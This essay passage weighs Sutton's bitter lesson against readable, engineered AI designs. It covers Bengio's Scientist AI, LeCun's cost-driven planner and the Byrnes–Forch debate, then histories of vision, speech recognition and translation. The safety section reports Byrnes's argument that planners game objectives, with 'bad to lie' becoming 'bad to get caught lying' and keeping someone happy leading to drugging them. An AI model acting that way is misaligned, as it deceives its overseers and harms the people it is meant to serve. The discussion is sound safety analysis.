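In CoinRun, an ordinary network learned the rule "go right" and followed it confidently. A Scientist AI that gave equal weight to the theories "the coin earns points" and "the right-hand wall earns points" would predict a 50% chance of earning points by running right when the coin is on the left. Developers could see from that prediction that the training data had not settled which theory was correct, before an agent acted on the wrong one.

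Nobody can calculate the sum exactly for realistic problems, because there are far too many theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a neural network can instead learn to sample theories with roughly the right probabilities. They expect the approximation to approach the exact answer as the network grows or trains for longer. Bengio's reply to the bitter lesson, then, is that his design also uses learning at scale, and that more computation makes its answers more trustworthy. *The Sweet Lesson* requires the same of a safety method.

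But the computation brings the answer closer only to what the data and the starting assumptions imply, which may not be the truth. Every such calculation begins with a prior, which gives each theory a weight before any data come in. If the prior favours "go right" as strongly as an ordinary network's inductive bias does, the system will be confidently wrong, and more computation will only approximate that wrong answer more closely. Critics suspect that an ensemble, a set of ordinary networks whose answers developers compare, would provide most of the benefit. Defenders reply that small ensembles haven't helped much in practice, and that the proper calculation might represent the range of theories much more efficiently.

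Paralysis is another worry, but a less serious one than it sounds. With a million theories under consideration, at least one will usually predict disaster, but theories that differ on details can still make the same prediction about what matters. If someone picks a building at random, any particular floor plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door. Likewise, a Scientist AI could be unsure how a plan would unfold and still be confident that nobody would get hurt.

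The most informative evidence for the design would come from a large-scale comparison between a Scientist AI and an ensemble that used the same amount of computation. Both would face situations like the moved coin, with many hidden coincidences that nobody had listed in advance. If the Scientist AI expressed doubt when it was warranted more often than the ensemble did, and got better at this with more computation, Bengio's main claim would have real support.

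### Planning towards a specified goal

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, wants AI to act only by planning towards objectives that people have specified. In the architecture he proposed in 2022, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how possible actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted results, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The architecture also has a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task. Training cannot change part of the cost, and LeCun would put guardrails in that part as permanent objectives alongside the task.

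LeCun's architecture is close to Sutton's own four-part agent. Its world model is learned and its plans come from search, so it relies mostly on the two methods Sutton favours. The main human contribution is the cost function. A critic who uses the bitter lesson against this architecture would have to explain why a fixed cost function limits it when fixed rewards do not limit Sutton's agent.

The planning half works on a modest scale. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it let robot arms pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The planner searched for movements whose predicted result matched a picture of the goal. Matching a picture is a very simple objective, so the result is little evidence about guardrails. LeCun has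 since left Meta and started AMI Labs to develop world models further.

A planner that minimises a cost function will also find ways around a badly written guardrail. Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher who focuses on brain algorithms, makes this objection in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). He argues that planning and reinforcement learning find actions that maximise an objective by any available means. "It's bad to lie" can then turn into "it's bad to get caught lying", and a goal of keeping a person happy can lead to drugging them. He considers systems that imitate people much less prone to this, but he doesn't think imitation can take AI far beyond human knowledge. Evolution gave people social instincts that restrain them, and he says researchers don't yet know how to build similar restraints into an AI, in LeCun's architecture or any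 other.

In the comments on that essay, Valentin Forch proposed a variation with a more familiar planner. He agreed that end-to-end reinforcement learning produces ruthless agents, but he thinks human intelligence owes more to perception than to any special way of choosing actions. People turn a confusing scene into a hierarchy of useful concepts much more robustly than current machines do. Planning methods with human-readable code already exist, such as searching a tree of possible actions and dropping the unpromising branches. So developers could train a system to perceive and use ordinary code to plan. Even if learning perception required end-to-end training, they could keep the resulting world model and discard the part that chose actions.

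Byrnes replied that people also learn to choose what to think about by trial and error. A mathematician whose proof strategy fails is less likely to try it on the next similar problem. Without this kind of learning, the system would lose much of its ability to work things out. Part of the disagreement is about words, since Forch counts some simple forms of reinforcement learning as classical methods and Byrnes does not. They agree that the component that chooses actions need not be complicated.

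Byrnes and Forch disagree mainly about whether anyone could read the world model. Byrnes imagines one with 10 million concepts and a billion links between them, all unlabelled. One link might record that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but an engineer would see only two numbered concepts and the strength of their connection. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such numbers. Forch suggested running plans inside the world model before carrying them out, and rejecting any that killed far more people than ordinary human behaviour does, but Byrnes asked how anyone would recognise deaths in a list of numbers.

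He added that a person consults and revises their picture of the world perhaps five times a second. An AI that learned this fast would keep changing what its engineers were trying to understand. If they stopped to inspect it after each revision, a competitor running 100,000 copies at full speed would overtake them.

Developers could train detectors that recognise death or injury in the world model's internal states. An automatic checker using them could run as fast as the planner, which would weaken the objection about speed. But the detectors are also learned, so they could pick up the wrong feature, like the coin-finder that learned to detect the right-hand wall. LeCun's guardrails have the same problem if the fixed cost function has to find "injury" in a learned representation. Engineers know from the structure where to look, but they still need an independent way to establish what the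 numbers represent.

Forch's best example was driving. He said that a model which reliably predicted a car and its surroundings for 30 seconds, even when someone was trying to fool it, would be extremely useful with a simple planner. Byrnes was thinking of a much more ambitious AI, one that could start companies and invent sciences without supervision. He thinks the market for such systems is so large that someone will eventually build them unless force prevents it. Forch proposed a collective embargo on superintelligence research and did not claim that his design would outcompete such systems. He therefore relies on a political agreement for the most general systems, and expects his design to compete on its merits in more limited work.

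### When AI does the engineering

Most of these designs need more skilled labour than end-to-end training does, because someone has to write the code, audit the world model or work out what its concepts mean. The strongest new argument in their favour is that AI will make this labour cheap.

In their 2025 interview, Patel suggested to Sutton that once AI systems can do research, the number of researchers will grow along with the number of chips. Methods that depend on enormous amounts of careful work might then become sensible again. Sutton questioned the premise, saying that if researchers already had such an AI, "then we're done". He also pointed out that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by learning from experience without human knowledge, and asked why an AI that could do the same would want another agent's expertise.

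AlphaZero is a good reason to doubt the value of building human knowledge into a program for a game it can practise endlessly. It doesn't settle whether cheap labour could make software readable, and readability matters more for safety than playing strength does.

Tomas B took up Patel's question on LessWrong, where one commenter thought it suggested a simpler explanation for the whole bitter lesson. On this account, computation grew exponentially while the supply of researchers stayed nearly constant, so any method that could use computation was going to receive the investment and win. Unlike Sutton's own explanation, this one doesn't assume that minds are too complex to understand. Both fit the historical record, but they imply different outcomes when labour is plentiful. The lesson may stop holding if scarce labour was the reason, whereas if complexity was the reason, millions of AI engineers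 would produce a program that worked but that nobody could follow.

Another participant, who uses the name Random Developer and used to work in robotics, expects some tasks to be too complex for readable hand-written code. One example is counting the palm trees in a 4K photograph, which contains about 25 million numbers. Random Developer thinks a huge number of superintelligent programmers might build a chatbot by hand-coding facts, but that it would fail when someone confronted it with something new. A function flexible enough to cope would itself contain huge tables of unreadable numbers, so even abundant programming labour would reproduce the unreadability that engineered designs are supposed to avoid.

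One reply is that no single task involves all of the world's complexity, so engineers could break the problem into parts that are simple enough to read. They could also use probabilistic programs, which handle vague categories much better than strict logic does. Some problems also favour knowledge over data. One participant notes that Newton's laws predict the positions of the planets better than a neural network trained on 10,000 examples would. A robot learning a new job may have only a handful of examples, so a compact rule that fits them could be very useful. Random Developer's experience is evidence against hand-engineering, because experts spent years trying and failing to hand-write methods for handling objects in cluttered rooms, and learned systems now do such things in demonstrations.

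A more practical objection is that developers would gain more by putting the same labour into deep learning. One commenter calculates that a machine learning researcher paid $1 million a year costs about as much as 30 of Nvidia's H100 chips. When an AI can do the same work on much less hardware, many small improvements that were too laborious will become worth making. The commenter expects machine learning itself to become fussier and full of special cases. The agents of Chen and colleagues already did this kind of work when they devised better safety training for ordinary models. Cheaper labour may therefore improve engineered designs without narrowing their gap with deep learning.

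That would still be progress for safety, because a customer or regulator who wanted a readable system could have one at a reasonable price, even if an unreadable one scored somewhat higher. Labour is no longer the obvious obstacle. Segerie and Gédéon estimated that Google's codebase took about 600,000 years of human work, and quoted a forecast that a leading developer would be able to run the equivalent of 1.8 million years with its 2030 model. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. This doesn't show that it can write readable replacements for trained networks, but researchers can test that directly.

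Researchers could take a trained network that does a useful job and have AI agents write a code replacement without large tables of learned numbers. Other agents would spend the same total budget improving the network. The researchers would then repeat the contest with ten and a hundred times the budget. If scarce labour explains the bitter lesson, the code should catch up with the network as budgets grow. If complexity explains it, the gap should persist, or close only when the code becomes too tangled to follow. To measure readability, a third group of agents could plant faults in the code and see whether reviewers found them.

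A first test on the flower recogniser would take little human work, because today's agents could attempt the sorting that Segerie and Gédéon had to do by hand. Success with one flower would prove little, because the argument from cheap labour holds only if the gap shrinks steadily across many tasks, including some that nobody has managed to program by hand, while reviewers keep finding the planted faults.

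## How learned features replaced hand-made ones in vision

Programs that name the object in a photograph went from mostly hand-designed to mostly learned within a few years of 2012. Of the four fields Sutton discusses, vision is the one where learned parts most clearly replaced hand-made ones, and a yearly contest left good records of which parts were replaced.

### A recognition pipeline of about 2010

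The University of Oxford's team called its three-stage entry in the ImageNet contest "a conventional pipeline" (ImageNet, 2012).

The program first took small patches of several sizes from all over the image. It described each patch with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a method that the computer scientist David Lowe published in 1999. SIFT divides a patch into a 4 × 4 grid and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. The resulting 128 numbers stay much the same when the lighting changes. The program also recorded colour statistics for each patch.

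A photograph yields thousands of these descriptors, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. Older systems grouped similar descriptors into clusters and counted how many fell into each, the method in the lecture slides *Bag-of-features for image classification* (2014). Oxford used a richer summary called a Fisher vector. Its software found K typical kinds of patch in the training images. For each new image, it then recorded how the patches near each kind differed from it, both on average and in their spread. If a descriptor has D numbers, a Fisher vector has

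2 × K × D

numbers. With 1,024 kinds of patch, this came to about 135,000 numbers for SIFT and as many again for colour.

The last stage was a set of linear classifiers, one per category, which learned from labelled photographs how much weight to give each number.

People designed the SIFT descriptor and the encoding rule, the typical patches were computed from unlabelled data, and only the classifiers were trained on labels. If SIFT discarded the detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, the classifiers could not recover it, however many labelled photographs they were trained on.

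Some teams built in much more knowledge of their subject. For a separate task on dog breeds, the University of Jena's team wrote a head-finder that looked for three circles in a triangle, representing the eyes and nose. The team reported that it failed on dark fur and in bad light. Jena's system was the most dog-specific of the three entered, and it came last, scoring 0.25 against 0.32 for a University of Tokyo team that used only general-purpose descriptors. No neural network had yet entered that task. The systems differed in other ways too, so the head-finder may not explain the whole gap.

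### The 2012 contest

The main task used about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that took raw pixel values as its input. Using only the supplied training data, AlexNet had an error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, the Tokyo team, so the fair gap is just under ten points. The usually quoted error of 15.3% is for a version trained on extra images. The three best pipeline teams finished within a point of one another. The organisers later found that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories.

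The pipelines could also use more computation, although that cluster of scores looks like the plateau Sutton describes. A team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA entered one version with 64,000 numbers per image and another with a million, and the larger version cut the error from 33% to 27%. Fisher vector methods continued to do well in the contest until 2014, according to the organisers' paper *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They were still improving, but neural networks improved much faster. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

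AlexNet was deeper than the pipelines, it learned its own features, and all its layers were trained together. *Deep Fisher Kernels* comes closer to isolating the effect of training layers together. It rewrote the Fisher vector pipeline as a layered network and trained the encoding and the classifier jointly to reduce the final errors. Accuracy improved significantly, though the division into stages stayed the same. This is better evidence for end-to-end training than AlexNet's victory, and it also shows that designers can get some of the benefit while keeping their stages.

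AlexNet had plenty of built-in structure. Five of its eight layers were convolutional, and some of these fed into pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood so that slight shifts matter less. People chose the number, size and order of the layers, and the network learned its 60 million parameters through training. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out that parts of such networks resemble the hand-made representations they replaced. They stacked one of those representations, the Fisher vector, in several layers and got results competitive with convolutional networks with less computation.

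LeCun had already trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but it took another 23 years before there was enough data and computing power for them to beat hand-made features on ordinary photographs. The scientist Michael Nielsen complains that Sutton's claim about what is "ultimately" most effective gives no time scale. For most of those 23 years, someone who needed a working system was probably better off with hand-made features.

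### Did convolution fall as well?

If learned structure always replaces built-in structure eventually, it should also replace convolution, which applies the same filters across the whole image and assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of this built-in structure. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image becomes a sequence of 196 patches. Attention lets every patch use information from every other patch from the first layer on, and the network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours.

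A vision transformer has to learn from data which parts of an image are near each other, and it largely does. After training, the network's internal codes for nearby positions were similar, and some early attention units drew mainly on nearby parts of the image. The transformer had learned part of the spatial structure that is built into convolution.

Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks do, which was a handicap when training data was scarce. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, transformers scored a few points below ResNets, the standard convolutional networks. On larger collections, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. On the full set of about 300 million, transformers needed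 two to four times less computation than ResNets to reach the same performance. Adding convolutional layers to a transformer helped when little computation was used but made no difference when much more was used. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

Patches still build in an assumption about space. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removed it by feeding a transformer individual pixels, and it worked. But the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. A 224 × 224 image has 256 times as many pixels as patches, so there are about 65,000 times as many pairs to compare. The researchers regard patches as a useful heuristic that trades accuracy for efficiency, and treat their pixel version as a tool for investigation.

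Three years after the first vision transformer, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that ResNets were a weak opponent. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, took a newer convolutional design called NFNet and trained it on about 4 billion labelled images. They compared its accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the first guess, with published results for transformers:

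| Network | Type | Training computation (chip-core hours) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The researchers estimated the transformers' computation rather than retraining them, and NFNet suits the chips they used. Differences of a tenth of a point mean little. Still, the transformers' two- to fourfold advantage in computation had disappeared. *CoAtNet* (2021), a hybrid of convolution and attention, had already reached 90.88% with about two thirds of ViT-G/14's computation.

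Smith and colleagues write that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. Their results support Sutton's view of what drives progress, but count against his view that built-in knowledge eventually holds a method back, since convolution did no visible harm at any scale they tried.

Newer studies suggest that how much architecture matters depends on the task and the amount of data. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026), researchers trained networks from scratch on a specialised set of microscope images. A convolutional network with 9 million parameters classified 89.9% of them correctly, compared with 84.8% for a transformer with 87 million. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares networks by how closely their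 internal activity matches that of the brain's visual areas. Architecture mattered a lot when training data were scarce, but the differences between architectures shrank with more training.

Convolutional networks and transformers still have different strengths in medical imaging. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained one network of each type on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans and tested them on 108 tasks. The convolutional network was better at outlining organs and locating lesions, which depend on precise position. The transformer was better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and writing reports. Large-scale training accentuated these strengths.

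The general network can also do the compute-intensive learning and pass the results on to a more structured one. For *DINOv3* (2025), Meta trained a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, then trained smaller transformers and convolutional networks to imitate it. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) used these smaller networks to detect changes in satellite images, and a convolutional one with 198 million parameters beat a transformer with 840 million.

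Transformers have displaced convolutional networks and become the usual choice for large general models, mostly for reasons other than better performance. Smith and colleagues mention a practical advantage: the same components can handle text and images. For image generation, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) gives another reason: transformers improved more predictably with added computation than older convolutional designs. Even there, *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaced a generator's attention with a new form of convolution and got better images 18% faster.

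### Twenty years of conference papers

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) tried to measure the lesson's influence across computer vision. They sampled about 200 papers a year from the 2005 to 2024 proceedings of CVPR, a leading conference in the field. Three language models scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as whether the work favoured learning over engineering and whether its method would improve with more computation.

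Scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search, the other method Sutton recommends, did not. Papers with higher total scores tended to be cited more, but the total score explained at most 17% of the variation in citations in any year, and less than 5% in most years.

No human expert checked the scores, and the models barely agreed with each other on one of the five questions. The 2024 figures are especially doubtful because Yousefi and Collins collected citation counts about a month after that year's conference.

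Even perfect scores would only show what researchers were working on. If the bitter lesson is true, it was also true in 2005, when most papers scored low, so the scores track the field's opinion rather than the truth of the lesson. Citations have the same problem, since researchers cite work that resembles their own. The graphs could look the same if the field had been wrong to accept the lesson. Testing the lesson requires comparing how well methods perform as computation grows, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues and Smith and colleagues did. The scores in the CVPR study did rise most steeply after AlexNet's victory, which fits the view that results changed researchers' minds.

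### What vision supports

Of the three claims known as the bitter lesson, vision most strongly supports the claim that learning beats hand-coding. Despite decades of work, nobody has found a formula for describing image patches that competes with learned features on general recognition. The claim that computation beats human knowledge holds for detailed knowledge, such as where a dog's eyes are, but so far not for an assumption as broad as convolution.

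This evidence supports end-to-end learning, but more narrowly than it seems to. Joint training helped even when the stages stayed in place. However, the interfaces that disappeared were never meant for people to read, and nobody could have checked a Fisher vector of 135,000 numbers for errors. Jena's head-finder was closer to the readable parts that safety researchers want, and it did badly. But its rule for finding heads was hand-written, so its results are weak evidence of how a learned head-finder that outputs a position would perform.

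Vincent Sitzmann, a computer vision researcher, argues that models that go straight from perception to action will absorb vision's separate tasks. He counts 3D reconstruction among the hand-crafted representations that the bitter lesson warns against. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a Brown University laboratory, argues that 3D shape is a measurable physical quantity, unlike a grammar that linguists invented. It notes that some 3D generators learn from fewer than a million objects, while image generators use billions of pictures. These are different tasks, and the paper concedes that the saving in data still needs to be quantified. If the saving holds up, a robot could have an intermediate representation that engineers can inspect and that also lets it learn from less data.

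## How single models replaced chained components in speech and translation

The stages of speech recognition and translation pipelines exchanged things people already understood, such as phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another), dictionary entries and written sentences, whereas the stages of vision pipelines mostly exchanged long lists of numbers. Single networks have still replaced most of these speech and translation stages, and in some cases have outperformed pipelines whose parts were also trained. The main exception is the written transcript that connects a speech recogniser to a program that translates or answers. Systems that use a transcript this way were still competitive in tests published in 2025 and 2026.

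### Speech recognition as a chain of models

A recogniser based on phonetic rules, like many entrants in DARPA's 1970s competition, first identifies the sounds and then the words they form. If the first stage mistakes a "p" for a "b", the second stage looks for the wrong word. The hidden Markov models that Sutton credits with winning the competition don't have to decide on the sounds before looking for the words.

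A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of an "s", each of which tends to produce certain sounds. The recogniser compares many possible word sequences W for the audio X and picks the one with the highest value of

P(X | W) × P(W).

The first term measures how well the audio fits the words. To calculate it, the recogniser looks up each word's phonemes in a pronunciation dictionary, and an acoustic model scores the audio against the matching states. The second term comes from a language model, which estimates how likely people are to say those words in that order.

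Passing on probabilities instead of decisions preserved more alternatives, but the interfaces still lost information. The recogniser could output only words in the dictionary, and it modelled only the pronunciations listed there. The model also treated each slice of audio as independent of its neighbours, given the state, even though an accent or a cold affects the whole sentence.

Speech recognisers based on hidden Markov models learned their probabilities from data but still used stages that people had chosen. Their success is therefore evidence for learning and computation, but not against dividing a recogniser into modules.

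Hybrid systems came next, with a neural network doing the acoustic scoring and feeding its estimates to the same Markov model, dictionary and language model. Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan published a book on this approach in 1993, but it became standard only around 2010, when researchers could train much deeper networks.

In *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (2019), Lüscher, Beck and colleagues describe how they built a speech recogniser from chained components. They trained it on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings with a "clean" test and a harder one. They first trained an older type of recogniser, without a neural network, and used it to label the sound at each moment of the training audio. The neural network then learned to predict these labels, including any that were wrong.

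They also had to choose how many categories of sound the network should distinguish. The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate,

(words substituted + words missed + words added) ÷ words spoken.

On the harder test, the error rate was 15.9% with 9,000 categories, 10.0% with 12,000 and 12.3% with 20,000. People had to choose the number of categories so that two stages would fit together, and a poor choice could account for more than a third of the errors.

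Still, improving the stages one at a time, without removing any, worked very well. On the harder test, the neural network cut the error rate from about 23% with the older recogniser to 10.0%. Training the network further on whole utterances, instead of separate moments, reduced it to 8.8%. A neural language model brought it to 5.5%, and a second one that reranked the candidates brought it to 5.0%.

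### One network from audio to text

*Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), by Google researchers and collaborators, proposed a network that receives audio and writes text one character at a time. One part encodes the audio, another selects the relevant moments, and a third writes the next character. These parts resemble the old stages, but training adjusts them all together to produce the right transcript, and nobody has to supply phonemes or a dictionary. On Google voice searches, the paper reported an error rate of 14.1% without a separate language model, compared with 8.0% for Google's best hybrid.

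Two years later, *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) reported that an improved version of the single network made fewer errors than Google's production system. Trained on 12,500 hours of speech, or about 15 million utterances, the network had an error rate of 5.6% on voice searches, compared with 6.7% for the production system. On dictation, the rates were 4.1% and 5.0%. The network took up 0.4 gigabytes, while the acoustic model, dictionary and language model it replaced took up 7.2 gigabytes.

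Both systems also used a separate 80-gigabyte language model to rerank their top candidates, so the more accurate system was not purely end-to-end. But without reranking, the single network's error rate was 5.8%, still lower than the production system's.

Critics of engineered designs can fairly cite this result, since the losing pipeline's main parts had also learned from data. But scale was not the only cause. On the same task, Chiu and colleagues cut the network's word error rate from 9.2% to 5.6% by changing its design and training. For example, they had it write fragments of words instead of single characters, let it attend to several moments of the audio at once, and trained it to minimise the expected number of wrong words. These changes required expertise in learning methods but very little knowledge of phonetics.

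Lüscher and colleagues got the opposite result in 2019, with much less data. Trained on LibriSpeech's full 960 hours, their best hybrid made over 15% fewer errors than their best single network on the clean test and over 40% fewer on the harder one. With only 100 hours, the gap was much larger:

| Trained on 100 hours | Clean test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 5.8% | 18.6% |
| Single network | 14.7% | 40.8% |

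The 100-hour comparison exaggerates the hybrid's advantage, because only the hybrid had a separate language model. In the 960-hour comparison, both systems had one. Lüscher and colleagues found that the gap shrank substantially as the training set grew, so the amount of data probably explains much of why Google's single network beat its hybrid. But Google also used different recordings and a different hybrid.

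Another team got more out of the same data with SpecAugment, a technique that hides random parts of the training audio. The team's single network came much closer to the hybrid, which made only 8% fewer errors on the clean test and 14% fewer on the harder one. The Aachen researchers kept working on hybrids, and in *The RWTH ASR System for TED-LIUM Release 2* (2020) they used SpecAugment to improve one.

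In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a single network that recognises speech in many languages. Many of the chains that researchers test today use its large version 3, from 2023, as their recogniser. The recogniser in a modern chain is therefore usually end-to-end itself, and the remaining interface is between it and the next component.

### From grammar rules to general language models

Early translation programs, from the 1950s on, used dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists. A typical program analysed the structure of a sentence, converted it to a structure in the other language, and produced the words. A wrong analysis at the start usually made the later steps wrong too, and linguists had to keep adding rules for exceptions.

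Statistical systems learned from existing human translations. In the phrase-based version, which became dominant in the early 2000s, a program extracted a table of short phrases and their likely translations. It then searched for the combination of phrases with the highest total score,

λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + λ₃h₃ + …

Each h is a score from one component, such as the phrase table, the language model or the word-order model. Each λ is a weight that developers tuned on sample translations. This design made it easy to add components, but each phrase's translation depended very little on the rest of the sentence. When the right translation of a verb depended on a subject fifteen words earlier, the components often could not take that subject into account.

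A neural translator chooses each word using the whole source sentence and everything it has written so far. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) compared Google's new network with the phrase-based system the company was then running. It reported about 60% fewer errors on several popular language pairs, based on human raters who saw the translations side by side. As with voice search, a single trained model beat a mature system of trained modules. The new system still included some hand-written rules, such as a correction for sentence length and a penalty for leaving parts of the source untranslated.

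The result could be very different when data were scarce. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish, using varying amounts of text. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| English words of training text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
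| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

Adding a language model trained on 2 billion additional words raised the phrase-based system's final score to 30.4, so more text could also provide most of the neural system's advantage at that point. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) estimates that 24.1 million words is about a million sentence pairs. Most of the world's language pairs have far fewer sentence pairs than that.

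Transfer learning improved neural translation for languages with little training data, without bringing back chained components. In *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Zoph, Yuret and colleagues (2016) trained a network on a language pair with plenty of data, then continued training it on a pair with little. This added 5.6 BLEU points on average across four languages. With two further improvements, the network came close to a strong syntax-based statistical system and beat it on one language pair. But the best results at the time came from using the neural model to rerank the statistical system's translations.

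Phrase-based and neural systems also failed differently. Koehn and Knowles tested systems trained on one kind of text on a German film subtitle meaning "Look around you". A phrase-based system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously wrong. A neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is good English but unrelated to the subtitle. In a sentence about police surrounding a man, the phrase-based system left the German verb untranslated, while the neural system mistranslated it to mean that they had stabbed him.

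When the phrase-based system's table had no entry for a word, it left a gap, so a reader could see which word it had failed on. The neural system had a better average score but did not show its failures this way. For safety, this difference may matter more than a few BLEU points, although nobody designed the phrase-based system to leave gaps for that reason. Koehn and Knowles also note that the reasons for a neural system's word choices are buried in large matrices of numbers.

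*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that general language models matched or surpassed specialised neural translators in recent annual competitions. Language models can also adjust their style on request, and explain or correct their own translations. Neither kind of system is a pipeline, so the competition results favour general training over specialised training but are not further evidence against modules.

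### How long each approach led

The approximate periods are:

| Approach | Period in the lead | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic rules | until the late 1970s | hidden Markov models |
| Hidden Markov models without deep networks | about 30 years, to around 2010 | hybrids |
| Hybrid speech recognisers | about 7 years at Google, to 2017; at least 9 years with less data | single networks |
| Translation rules | about 50 years, to the early 2000s | phrase-based statistics |
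| Phrase-based translation | about 13 years, to 2016 | neural translation |
| Specialised neural translation | about 8 years, to around 2024 | general language models |

These dates are for well-funded research and widely spoken languages. Products often changed later, and phrase-based systems remained better for longer where data were scarce. Each method has stayed ahead for less time than the one before, partly because computing power and data have grown quickly. A company that chose hidden Markov models in 1985 could have kept them for 25 years without falling behind, but one that adopted hybrids in 2010 had less than half that time.

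### Speech translation still uses chains

Chained systems are still widely used for speech translation, although these two histories suggest that direct models would have displaced them by now. A traditional speech translator runs a recogniser, then a text translator and, if the output is spoken, a speech synthesiser. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces this arrangement to JANUS, a system from the 1990s, and attributes its continued use to its modularity.

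A chained system has three drawbacks. If the recogniser gets a name wrong, the translator will translate the wrong name. The transcript passed between them also leaves out tone, emphasis and emotion, so a sarcastic "great" looks like a sincere one. Finally, running several models in turn takes time. A direct system can, in principle, avoid all three problems.

In the broadest comparison so far, Papi and colleagues tested 12 chains, 4 older direct systems and 6 "speech LLMs", language models that accept audio as well as text. The tests covered 13 language pairs and nine conditions, including noise, accents, hesitations and long talks. Chains were the most reliable overall, but the newest speech LLMs matched or beat them in various settings. The trade publication Slator covered the original December 2025 version under the headline *Cascades Still Outperform SpeechLLMs in Translation, Study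 Finds*. The revised version is slightly more favorable to speech LLMs.

The best single models and the best chains often had similar scores. Voxtral, a speech LLM, scored 94.7 out of 100 when translating sentences read aloud in English, and the best chain scored 93.6. On speeches in the European Parliament, Voxtral scored 91.4 and the best chain 92.5. Voxtral also scored higher on recordings that switched between languages, 91.9 to 90.2, perhaps because a recogniser tends to handle one language at a time.

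Including a language model mattered more than whether the system was a chain. Seamless, an older direct model, scored 77.1 on the English speeches in Parliament. When Papi and colleagues used Seamless only to transcribe the speeches and had a language model translate the transcript, the score rose to 91.1. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) made similar comparisons using an ordinary neural translator instead of a language model. Chains generally did better there too, and Whisper was the only competitive direct system.

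These results are limited because Papi and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, which excludes the largest commercial ones, and used automatic scores rather than human judges.

Chains are also popular for live translation, where the program has to start translating before the speaker finishes. They performed best in that category at IWSLT 2025, the field's annual evaluation, according to *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026). The MLLP-VRAIN UPV team chose a chain again in 2026. It hopes the chain will also show which components to combine in a future speech LLM, so it doesn't regard the choice as permanent.

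More recent evidence favours direct systems when the output is spoken. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tested four systems, including the speech LLM Qwen3-Omni. For translation into English, Qwen3-Omni scored 0.880 and the two chained systems scored 0.861 and 0.852. For translation out of English, it scored 4.32 out of 5 for how natural its speech sounded, while the chained systems scored 2.66 and 2.41.

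The benchmark's explanation is that errors build up along a chain. That may be true, but the systems used different language models and synthesisers, so the chains may have had weaker parts. Replacing the synthesiser could shrink the large gap in naturalness. *HydraQE* (2026) also found that a direct system beat chains at a related task, estimating the quality of speech translations.

No speech translation system yet conveys a speaker's intent as well as a person does. In *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) found that the best entry scored 1.2 points below people on a 5-point scale. Access to the audio makes it possible to preserve intent, but developers also have to train systems to do so.

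### Why chains have lasted here

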